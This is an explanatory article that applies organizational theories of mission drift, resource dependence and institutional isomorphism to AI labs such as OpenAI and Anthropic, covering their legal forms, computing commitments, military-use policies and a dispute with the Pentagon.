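# Mission drift at commercializing AI labs: causes, safeguards and evidence

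## What mission drift means, and the AI labs to which it is applied

Mission drift occurs when an organization's actions move away from its stated purpose, whether or not anyone decided that they should. The term comes mostly from research on social enterprises, which are businesses that try to solve a social problem by selling something. A common example is a small lender that set out to serve the poor and gradually moved to larger loans for better-off borrowers. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems began with a promise to make the technology safe or to benefit everyone and have since become very large commercial ventures, which raises the question of whether they have drifted too.

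OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by people who left OpenAI to build a lab with more emphasis on safety. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising $81.3 billion. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, put its revenue for the first nine months of that year at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The comparison below also covers Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. The legal scholar Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, observes that the leading companies all describe their missions in remarkably similar words about benefiting humanity, but concludes that they resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. The companies reject that conclusion, and much of the disagreement is about what a mission is and what it means to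 leave one.

A mission is an organization's account of why it exists and how it should act. It is usually written down, in a charter or certificate of incorporation for example, though outsiders also infer a mission from years of consistent conduct. A hybrid organization pursues both a social purpose and commercial income. A charity that runs a second-hand shop is a simple hybrid, since the clothes it sells have little to do with the people it helps. An AI lab is a harder case because the product it sells is also the source of the dangers its mission addresses.

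### Five corporate terms

A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for what it does, but it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose and may not distribute it to the people who run it. A fiduciary duty is the legal obligation of someone who manages affairs for others, such as a company director, to act with care and loyalty on their behalf. Directors of an ordinary American corporation owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, so OpenAI made an unusual claim when it wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, and it entitles the holder to part of the company's value after its debts are paid. Most shares also carry votes, though a company can issue shares that have votes and no claim on the money, or the reverse.

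A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good, and the directors judge how much each of the three interests should count. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. An American company must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO* explains that the company cannot sell the shares until that statement takes effect.

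### Drift as a gap that audiences perceive

Grimes, Williams and Zhao present the most developed theory of mission drift in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019). They distinguish an organization's identity, which is what its members consider central and distinctive about it, from its image, which is what outsiders consider central and distinctive. They define drift as a break that an outside audience perceives between what the organization does and that audience's image of it. By this definition, a change that no outsider notices is not drift, and two audiences with different images of a company can disagree about whether it has drifted without either being wrong.

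Grimes and colleagues trace mission drift to what they call values-based complexity, in which organizations answer to many groups whose values conflict and keep changing. A university, for instance, has to satisfy regulators, accreditors, ranking agencies, journals and students. Under such pressure, leaders and staff lose a clear sense of which priority counts and eventually act in ways that break with the established pattern. Grimes and colleagues sort these inconsistent actions by how far leaders coordinate them and how close they are to the core of the business.

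Coordination means that leaders design and oversee the change. Google planned its moves into robotics and biotechnology, and outsiders mostly saw these ventures as extensions of a search company. Nike's leaders, by contrast, had only loosely coordinated the ethically questionable supply chain decisions that activists exposed in the 1990s. Coordinated action is more likely when an organization pays close, open-minded attention to its surroundings. The theory's term for this is mindfulness, and its model case is Royal Dutch Shell, which has used scenario planning for half a century.

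Core actions change what a company offers and whom it serves, while peripheral ones change things like administration or marketing tactics. In this theory, whether an organization changes its core depends on how freely its leaders can use resources. Leaders with very little freedom make the changes their funders want. Leaders with a great deal of it take on risky ventures, as America Online did when it bought Time Warner for $165 billion after investors had bid up its stock. Organizations in the middle tend to leave the core alone, so the theory predicts a U-shaped relation between leaders' freedom and changes to the core. The big AI labs seem to sit at both ends of this curve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $131 billion in hand at Anthropic before its share sale, but also roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. The theory predicts changes to the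 core whichever figure matters more.

Audiences then judge the change on two independent scales, authenticity (how well the action fits the organization's image) and responsiveness (how well it fits a changing environment). Coordination protects authenticity because outsiders see a planned change as reasoned rather than careless. Change at the core shows that the organization has noticed its environment is changing, which improves responsiveness. Netflix did well when it began to produce its own programmes. Liz Claiborne, which made formal office clothes for women, responded to the spread of casual dress with piecemeal initiatives and declined. Drift can therefore be adaptive, and in a summary for investors Grimes called the assumption that it must do damage "lazy and often false".

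Drift that is adaptive for a company may not be adaptive for the people its mission is meant to serve. Most of the favourable cases concern companies that survived or grew, and in an ordinary business, survival and customer satisfaction go together reasonably well. But the beneficiaries of a social mission may never buy anything. A lab could respond very well to its market and leave the public worse off, and its drift would still score as responsive on these two scales.

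Grimes and colleagues use the term mission work for an organization's efforts to close the perceived gap. An organization that looks inauthentic starts with talk. It may play the change down (containing), defend it as consistent with the mission (justifying), or widen the mission until old and new activities both fit (abstracting), as Tesla Motors did when it dropped "Motors" from its name. If talk fails, the organization changes its governance. Nike tightened central control and issued a code of conduct for its supply chain, while Disney separated the offending activity by releasing its films for mature audiences under the Touchstone name. An organization that looks unresponsive can set up visible structures that leave its main business untouched, as oil companies do when they advertise their small investments in alternative energy. If that does not work, it can let its units make more of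 the decisions or bring different people onto its board.

In this theory, persuasive talk closes a perceived gap between actions and stated purpose just as well as a change of conduct does. That may accurately describe how reputations work, but it is a poor basis for holding anyone to a promise. A better basis is to compare actions directly with the stated purpose, regardless of how audiences see them. The theory has also yet to be tested. Grimes and colleagues based its propositions on earlier research and well-known corporate stories, and did not measure anything themselves.

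### One mission or several

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that the theory assumes every organization has one clear mission that all its important audiences accept. They pointed out that almost all organizations manage several goals, and that what drift means depends on how those goals relate to one another.

Mission drift is easier to judge in an organization with a single mission, because observers can check its actions against one purpose. An organization with segregated missions pursues its goals in separate units, each with its own staff and its own public, so the same decision can seem faithful to one group and a betrayal to another. An organization with integrated missions claims that its goals form a coherent whole, which makes it unclear what anyone should measure drift against. For example, if a nanotechnology start-up spends more on scientific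 research, it might be retreating from commerce or investing in later products. How observers interpret the spending will depend on the "theory of integration", the account of how the goals support each other, and on whether they believe it.

This reverses some of the earlier predictions. Grimes and colleagues argue that conflicting values pull an organization off course. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue instead that an organization with two goals needs people around it who care about each, because each group then guards against the other becoming dominant. If they are right, a hybrid organization in which everyone wanted the same thing would be in more danger. They also doubt that audiences forgive drift more readily when it is planned. Research on violated expectations suggests that audiences punish deliberate departures from a mission more harshly than accidental ones, at least where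 the mission is single or segregated.

An organization with an integrated mission can better defend itself against a charge of mission drift, because it can show how a deliberate change fits that mission. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor, accused several lenders of mission drift after many in the field had chosen for-profit status. According to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues, his criticism lost force once defenders argued that only public capital could bring such loans to enough people. Audiences accepted this argument, but their acceptance does not show that it was true.

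### When commercial success is supposed to serve safety

Anthropic comes close to a pure case of an integrated mission. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported a message that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote after the share sale, saying that the stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". In this account, financial success reinforces the company's commitment to its mission. But when Anthropic announced a new trustee, it described a public benefit corporation as a company that exists "to balance commercial success with generating social and public good", which implies that the two can conflict.

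How to interpret a lab's revenue growth depends on which of these accounts is right. If revenue pays for safety research and gives a careful lab influence over its rivals, a thirteenfold rise means the mission is succeeding. If selling and safety compete for the same researchers and the same weeks before a release, the rise may be a symptom of drift. Revenue would rise under either account, so the way to tell them apart is to look at what a lab does when sales and safety conflict and it has to give something up.

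Lévesque's verdict is about such cases. Amodei promised the opposite in his message, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over training and deployment and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, was unsure after reading the prospectus. He thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and he noted its claim that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to speed up the building of better AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the duty to balance, but the shares opened 34% above the offering price. Buyers may have thought the mission was good for business, or doubted that it would ever cost them much.

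OpenAI looks more like the segregated type, at least in its formal structure. Since 2019 it has kept its commercial business in a separate company under a nonprofit, although both state the same mission. A grant by the nonprofit and a product launch by the company can therefore please different audiences, and neither shows much about the other.

### Strategic change, revised missions and insincerity

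In its list of risks for investors, Anthropic warns that competitive pressure, the departure of senior people or very fast growth could lead it away from its mission, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. This is a good description of drift in the narrow sense, because the company could move away from its mission without anyone choosing to do so.

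Open strategic change differs because leaders decide on a new course and say so. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it the option of going public. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues want to separate such decisions from drift, which earlier researchers understood as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect. The distinction has some merit, but an announcement shows only that somebody made a choice, and a new course that leads away from the stated purpose is still drift.

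A company can revise its mission without changing what it does. Willison (2026) compared copies of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation. In the 2021 version, the company committed to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later versions for humanity's long-term benefit. The change is small and perhaps innocent. Still, anyone who checks conduct against a mission has to specify which version they are using, since managers can rewrite a purpose to suit what they already do.

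An organization can only drift from a mission it once held sincerely. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), comes close to saying that Anthropic never did. The columnist counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the company's 318-page prospectus and contrasted them with its admission that it could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose. This is weak evidence of insincerity, because companies routinely warn in prospectuses that they may not achieve their goals.

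Later conduct is often just as ambiguous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a delay to the company's IPO. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) linked the delay to worries about safety. *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026) reported that Brockman later described the first two quarters of that year as "pretty rough" for the business. A lab sincerely worried about safety might well have waited, but so might a company that wanted better financial results first. Evidence from the founding years is more useful for judging sincerity, especially evidence of sacrifices the founders made before they had a reputation to protect.

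### Legal forms of the four labs

A change in a lab's legal form is not in itself mission drift, because legal form determines who the directors answer to but not what they do. Labs have also changed form in different directions. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, while xAI began as a benefit corporation and gave up that status about a year later.

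| Lab | Founding purpose | Original form | Later changes | Present form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | Nonprofit, December 2015 | March 2019: new subsidiary with a cap on investors' profits. October 2025: the business becomes a PBC with ordinary stock | PBC under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation; no public listing |
| Anthropic | AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" | Delaware PBC, 2021 | 2023: addition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects certain directors. November 2026: IPO | PBC with shares on the Nasdaq exchange |
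| Google DeepMind | "Solve intelligence"; now "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Private British company (DeepMind), 2010 | January 2014: purchase by Google. April 2023: merger with the research group Google Brain | Part of Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation |
| xAI | "Understand the true nature of the universe" | Nevada benefit corporation, March 2023 | By May 2024: end of benefit status. March 2025: merger with the social network X. February 2026: purchase by SpaceX. June 2026: SpaceX's IPO | Part of SpaceX, a listed for-profit company |

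## How dependence on investors and suppliers changes an organization's goals

An organization has to satisfy whoever supplies the resources it cannot operate without. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built resource dependence theory on this observation in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). The theory explains how an organization can drift from its mission even when its leaders believe in it as firmly as ever, because they may spend their time keeping those resources available.

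Suppose a charity clinic treats people without insurance, and only the county government gives grants large enough to pay its doctors. The county requires the clinic to report how many patients it sees each month and bases the next grant on that number. The clinic's managers shorten appointments, which the county never asked for, and favour patients with simple complaints. After a few years the staff describe their job as seeing as many people as possible, although nobody at the clinic decided to change its purpose.

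In the example, as in the theory, an organization needs a scarce input, few providers can supply it, those providers attach conditions, and the organization adopts goals that fit them. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, a supplier has more power when its input is more important, when it has more freedom to decide who gets it, and when the customer has fewer alternatives. Dependence can also be mutual. A supplier that earns most of its income from one customer has to keep that customer happy, so power comes from an imbalance in how much each depends on the other.

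Organizations can resist this pressure by finding a second supplier, building up reserves, producing the input themselves or merging with the company that provides it. The theory is therefore hard to refute, since both giving in and resisting count in its favour. It is more useful for identifying where pressure on a mission will come from than for predicting that an organization will give in.

### Hart and Zingales's model of amoral drift

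Owners can also push a company away from its social commitments, even when most of them would prefer it to behave well. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this amoral drift and explained how it happens in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, later applied the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

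Suppose a listed company avoids a practice that would be profitable but harmful. A bidder plans to adopt the practice and can therefore offer shareholders more than the current price. Each shareholder who sells collects the extra money on his own shares. The harm follows only if the bid succeeds, and one person's decision rarely settles that. In simplified form, a shareholder accepts the offer when

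s × G > p × λ × H

Here G is the total premium the bidder offers for the company, and s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns. H is the harm to society, expressed in money. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight he would give that harm if he had caused it, and p is the chance that his decision determines the outcome.

In this example, the premium is $1 billion, the harm is $5 billion and every shareholder has a λ of 0.2. A shareholder certain of deciding the outcome would feel responsible for $1 billion of harm. These figures and the chances of deciding the outcome in the table are made up for illustration.

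| Stake | Gain from selling | Chance of deciding | Harm he feels responsible for | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | 30% | $300 million | Refuses |
| 0.0001% | $1,000 | 1 in 10 million | $100 | Accepts |

The two shareholders care equally about the harm but decide differently. If small shareholders own most of the company, the bid succeeds, and shareholders gain $1 billion while society suffers $5 billion of harm.

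This result requires a shareholder's chance of deciding the outcome to shrink faster than his stake, because a smaller stake also means a smaller gain. If his chance were one in a million, the same as his share of the company, his gain and the harm he feels responsible for would both be $1,000. His chance could plausibly shrink faster than his stake when everyone expects the bid to succeed comfortably, since a 10% block might still stop it but a single small holding could not. In a close contest, small shareholders would have more reason to refuse the bid.

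The outcome also changes if shareholders vote on the practice itself. A small shareholder then receives the extra profit only if the practice wins the vote, so the chance that his vote decides the result multiplies both the profit and the harm, and cancels out. He compares a gain of $1,000 with $1 billion of harm and votes against the practice. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to ask their shareholders about such questions.

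Amoral drift can happen without a takeover, because a board that wants to keep its position can adopt the harmful practice before a bidder does, leaving the bidder with nothing more to offer shareholders. Hart and Zingales add that directors tend to believe they have a legal duty to maximize share value, so they may adopt the practice even when there is no bidder.

The model assumes that many small shareholders own the company, that a bidder can win control by buying their shares, and that the law does not make the company pay for the harm. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and a nonprofit controls its business. Its investors are few and large, and by the model's logic a large shareholder should feel more responsible for the outcome. That helps only if the shareholder gives the harm some weight, and a fund manager investing for clients may give it none. Anthropic's shares now trade freely,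 but buying every share on the market would not give a bidder control, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a single special share.

The takeover threat is therefore weak at both labs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses instead on the danger from employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. Suppliers would matter even without such a stake, because both labs need their chips and data centres to train models.

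### From donors to Microsoft

OpenAI was first funded by donors, who had no claim on its profits. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million. Its researchers meanwhile came to believe that progress would depend on ever more computing power, costing billions of dollars. In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could sell equity but capped investors' returns, and moved employees into it. It advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*.

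Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, renting it computing power from Microsoft's data centres. When OpenAI announced the deal, it said that building a product would be the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Three years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within a few months Microsoft had invested another $10 billion.

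This sequence closely fits resource dependence theory. It is better evidence than most because OpenAI described building products as a departure from its focus in the 2019 announcement, before it became a product company. But it does not prove that the need for money caused the change. OpenAI has since defended early releases as a way to let society adapt to AI gradually, and its leaders may have come to believe this for reasons unrelated to Microsoft.

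Microsoft's position gave it influence beyond its contracts, most visibly in November 2023, when its offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. OpenAI has since become freer to choose its suppliers. Under the October 2025 recapitalization, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which had let it claim new business before any rival. But in the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

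### What Anthropic has raised and what it owes

Anthropic disclosed its finances through September 2026 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By then it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in nine months, more than half of its operating expenses.

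Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for those months, but $94.3 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, its notes became more valuable, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. The operating loss, which excludes these changes, was $1.26 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It does not need investors' money to cover large daily losses.

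Anthropic's dependence comes from its purchase and lease commitments, which it put at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that this figure excludes $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under contracts without a fixed price.

Press reports gave several lower totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces $518 billion to an earlier confidential draft and $807 billion to an estimate by MarketWatch, which combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen. Anthropic left the total blank in its public filing of October 26. The November figure is the better one to use because it is Anthropic's own and the most recent, although it too covers contracts with different terms.

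Anthropic must pay about $69.8 billion within twelve months of September and $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in roughly $68 billion over a year before staff costs, slightly less than the first year's payments. The share sale brought in about $79.4 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes plans to sell a further $26 billion in shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those sales and the money already in hand would cover a little over half of the payments due by 2030. Customers, lenders or new investors will have to supply the rest.

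### The conditions attached to Anthropic's computing power

Anthropic must pay for much of the computing capacity it has ordered even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less with Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. But Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), and Newmoney reported that five of them accounted for a quarter of revenue.

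Suppliers also finance some of the AI labs' purchases. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported that when Anthropic agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and will provide up to $15 billion more in instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity.

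Other funding depends directly on sales. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The chip supplier Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes instead of cash for lease payments. If Anthropic fails to meet the revenue conditions, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom may convert them into shares at 85% of the market price. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) notes that converting at this discount would dilute other shareholders more heavily.

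These terms work much like the clinic's patient count. If Anthropic held back a product for safety reasons and missed its revenue conditions as a result, its financing would become more expensive, even if Broadcom had no opinion about when Anthropic should release a model. The size of this pressure depends on how close the company comes to the thresholds, and with revenue up thirteenfold in a year, it may be far from them. The pressure would be strongest after a disappointing year, when a delay would also be hardest to explain to shareholders.

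Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board. These terms limit what Amazon can demand, but they do not reduce a payment of $110 billion. Safeguards that cover only votes and board seats will not address the influence that comes from such a payment.

Anthropic also sells through Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Its relationships with their cloud businesses brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so a break with one of them could lose it customers as well as computing power. All three develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which cites the earlier draft.

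Anthropic has nevertheless done much of what Pfeffer and Salancik would advise. It runs its models on several makes of chip and can shift work between them. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun to lease equipment for data centres that partners will operate for it. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) says the aim is to rely less on suppliers that are also competitors. Anthropic's partners also depend on it. Amazon has built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models, and the three cloud companies are counting on its payments for years to come.

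Anthropic is worried about depending on rivals, but one of its newer suppliers, SpaceX, owns the rival lab xAI. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This arrangement is easier to leave than the others. In the earlier draft, when the deal was worth $84.5 billion, Anthropic could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice.

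Anthropic also argues that money from public investors gives it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. This is probably true, since investors who buy shares on the Nasdaq don't require the company to use a particular chip. But a company that expects to raise more money this way has to care about its share price. Even if takeovers are impossible, the small shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model can still sell when safety becomes expensive, and they will feel no more responsible for the consequences than before.

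### Whether the mission requires the capital

The labs reply that their missions require a lot of money. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's founders make a similar case to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company presents its share sale as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI.

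The argument for taking commercial capital is roughly that the most serious dangers will come from the most capable models, and researchers can study those dangers properly only if they have such models. A lab with a leading product can also influence competitors and governments in ways a small institute cannot. Building leading models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and donors have never come close to providing that much. On this argument, a lab that refuses commercial capital also gives up its mission.

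Critics can accept the costs and still reject the conclusion, because the labs chose the strategy that requires so much capital. An organization could promote safe AI by testing other companies' models, developing safety methods that everyone can use, or advising governments. This work would need funding, but not $895 billion. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

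Anthropic's spending supports part of this objection. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the company used less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing budget in the first half of 2026 to serve customers. Most of the remainder went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, so most of the need for capital comes from the decision to keep building better models.

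Anthropic would argue that it has little choice but to stay at the frontier, since customers will move to a competitor once its models are better. This is a good business argument, but it supports the mission only if the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. That can't be judged from revenue or computing capacity. It depends on how much safety knowledge the lab produces, whether its rivals use that knowledge, and how much its presence speeds up the race between labs. People who share Anthropic's goals disagree about all three.

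Dependence would make Anthropic's strategy difficult to abandon if it were wrong, though the objection does not show that it is. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Its leaders may sincerely believe that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, but the company also has payments to make until 2045, even during a pause. If its leaders concluded that building frontier models had made the world more dangerous, the company could end its agreement with SpaceX at fairly short notice, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft whatever remained of the $276 billion.

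## Why organizations in one field grow alike

Resource dependence theory explains how suppliers and funders change a single organization. It explains less well why organizations with different funders, owners and histories often end up with similar structures and rules. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprint 2000), called this institutional isomorphism. They argued that it comes more from the state and the professions than from the market. It happens within a field, meaning the organizations that provide a similar service and their suppliers, customers and regulators. Once a field has formed, managers who are sensibly trying to improve their own organizations make them more alike.

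This matters for mission drift because an organization with an unusual purpose often has unusual rules. If it drops those rules to fit in with others in its field, it may lose the purpose too, even if nobody meant to abandon it.

### Coercion, imitation and shared norms

In coercive isomorphism, organizations adjust to the requirements or known disapproval of a government or funder they depend on. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts an example that DiMaggio and Powell saw firsthand. WNET, New York's public television station, relied on government funding, which the Reagan administration had slashed. The station came under pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington.

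Mimetic isomorphism occurs when managers who can't tell which methods work copy an organization that seems successful. The television station WNET had many small, autonomous departments, and its consultants recommended a more top-down structure to "make the sleepy nonprofit seem modern". The station came to look like any other broadcaster, but that didn't necessarily mean it made better programmes.

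Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People train at the same schools, learn the same idea of good practice and take it from one employer to the next. In 1979 Powell was teaching at Yale's management school, which sent graduates into nonprofits and government as well as business. Suppose a museum hires one of these graduates as its director, and she introduces the planning cycle and performance targets she learned about at Yale. She believes competent directors run museums this way, and so do her classmates at other museums. No donor has asked for the changes, and she isn't copying another museum.

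Competition can also make organizations alike, because those with worse methods lose customers until they change or close. Suppose every hospital in a city buys the same expensive scanner. Hospitals without one may have been losing patients. But the cause may instead have been institutional pressure, if an insurer required the scanner, managers copied the most famous hospital, or the doctors had all trained on that machine. Institutional pressures work through approval rather than results, so they can spread a method that improves nothing.

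Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of why organizations grew alike. The review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* notes that many researchers reversed the theory. They treated isomorphism as the reason practices spread, but DiMaggio and Powell had meant it as a result of that spread.

DiMaggio and Powell linked isomorphism, the tendency of organizations in a field to grow alike, to dependence on a few sources of resources, ambiguous goals, uncertain technology and a strong profession. AI labs meet all of these conditions, so the theory should apply to them if it applies anywhere. They buy from the same few chip and cloud suppliers, hire one another's researchers and pursue the highly ambiguous goal of benefiting humanity.

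### How the labs loosened their rules on military use

The labs' rules on military use make a good test because the companies wrote them down and the changes have dates. In about thirteen months, four companies with very different legal forms changed their rules in the same direction.

| Date | Company | Earlier rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed the general ban, but kept a ban on developing weapons or harming people |
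| June 2024 | Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | Allowed exceptions for selected government agencies, such as foreign intelligence analysis, but kept its limits on weapons |
| November 2024 | Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed the pledge and promised human oversight and respect for international law |

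OpenAI moved first, so it was not copying a similar change by the other three. It said that some national security work fitted its mission, citing cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its main partner, Microsoft, already sold cloud services to the military and may have wanted the change, but no public document shows that it asked for it. There is more evidence that OpenAI was responding to new customers than to any of the three institutional pressures. The same is true of Anthropic's exceptions, which made possible a partnership with Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir that November.

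There is somewhat more evidence of coercion in Meta's case, though any coercion was informal. Meta announced its exception days after the press reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted one of its Llama models, which anyone can download. Meta argued that American open models would help the United States stay ahead of China. Such publicity gives a company good reason to show Washington that it supports the United States. But the timing is the only evidence of coercion, and Meta may have planned the change before the reports.

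Google's earlier pledge was a product of normative pressure. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its pledge on weapons. It then stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, citing its values. When Google removed the pledge in 2025, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead AI development. Google may have been imitating its rivals, since three of them had already loosened their rules. But its decision would have looked the same if it had been responding on its own to the same defence budget.

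Google also has the weakest defence against a charge of mission drift, because it gave up a specific promise. OpenAI's founding purpose doesn't mention armed forces, and supporters of these changes argue that helping a democracy defend itself benefits the public.

Hiring offers some evidence of normative pressure. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. People with this background probably see defence work as normal and respectable. However, a company may hire them because it has already decided to sell to the government. People in their profession also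 have their own views about what the military should not do.

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Up to then, the labs had behaved much as the theory predicts.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more commonly associated with foreign adversaries. The department formalized the label in early March, and contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude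 in their military work.

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

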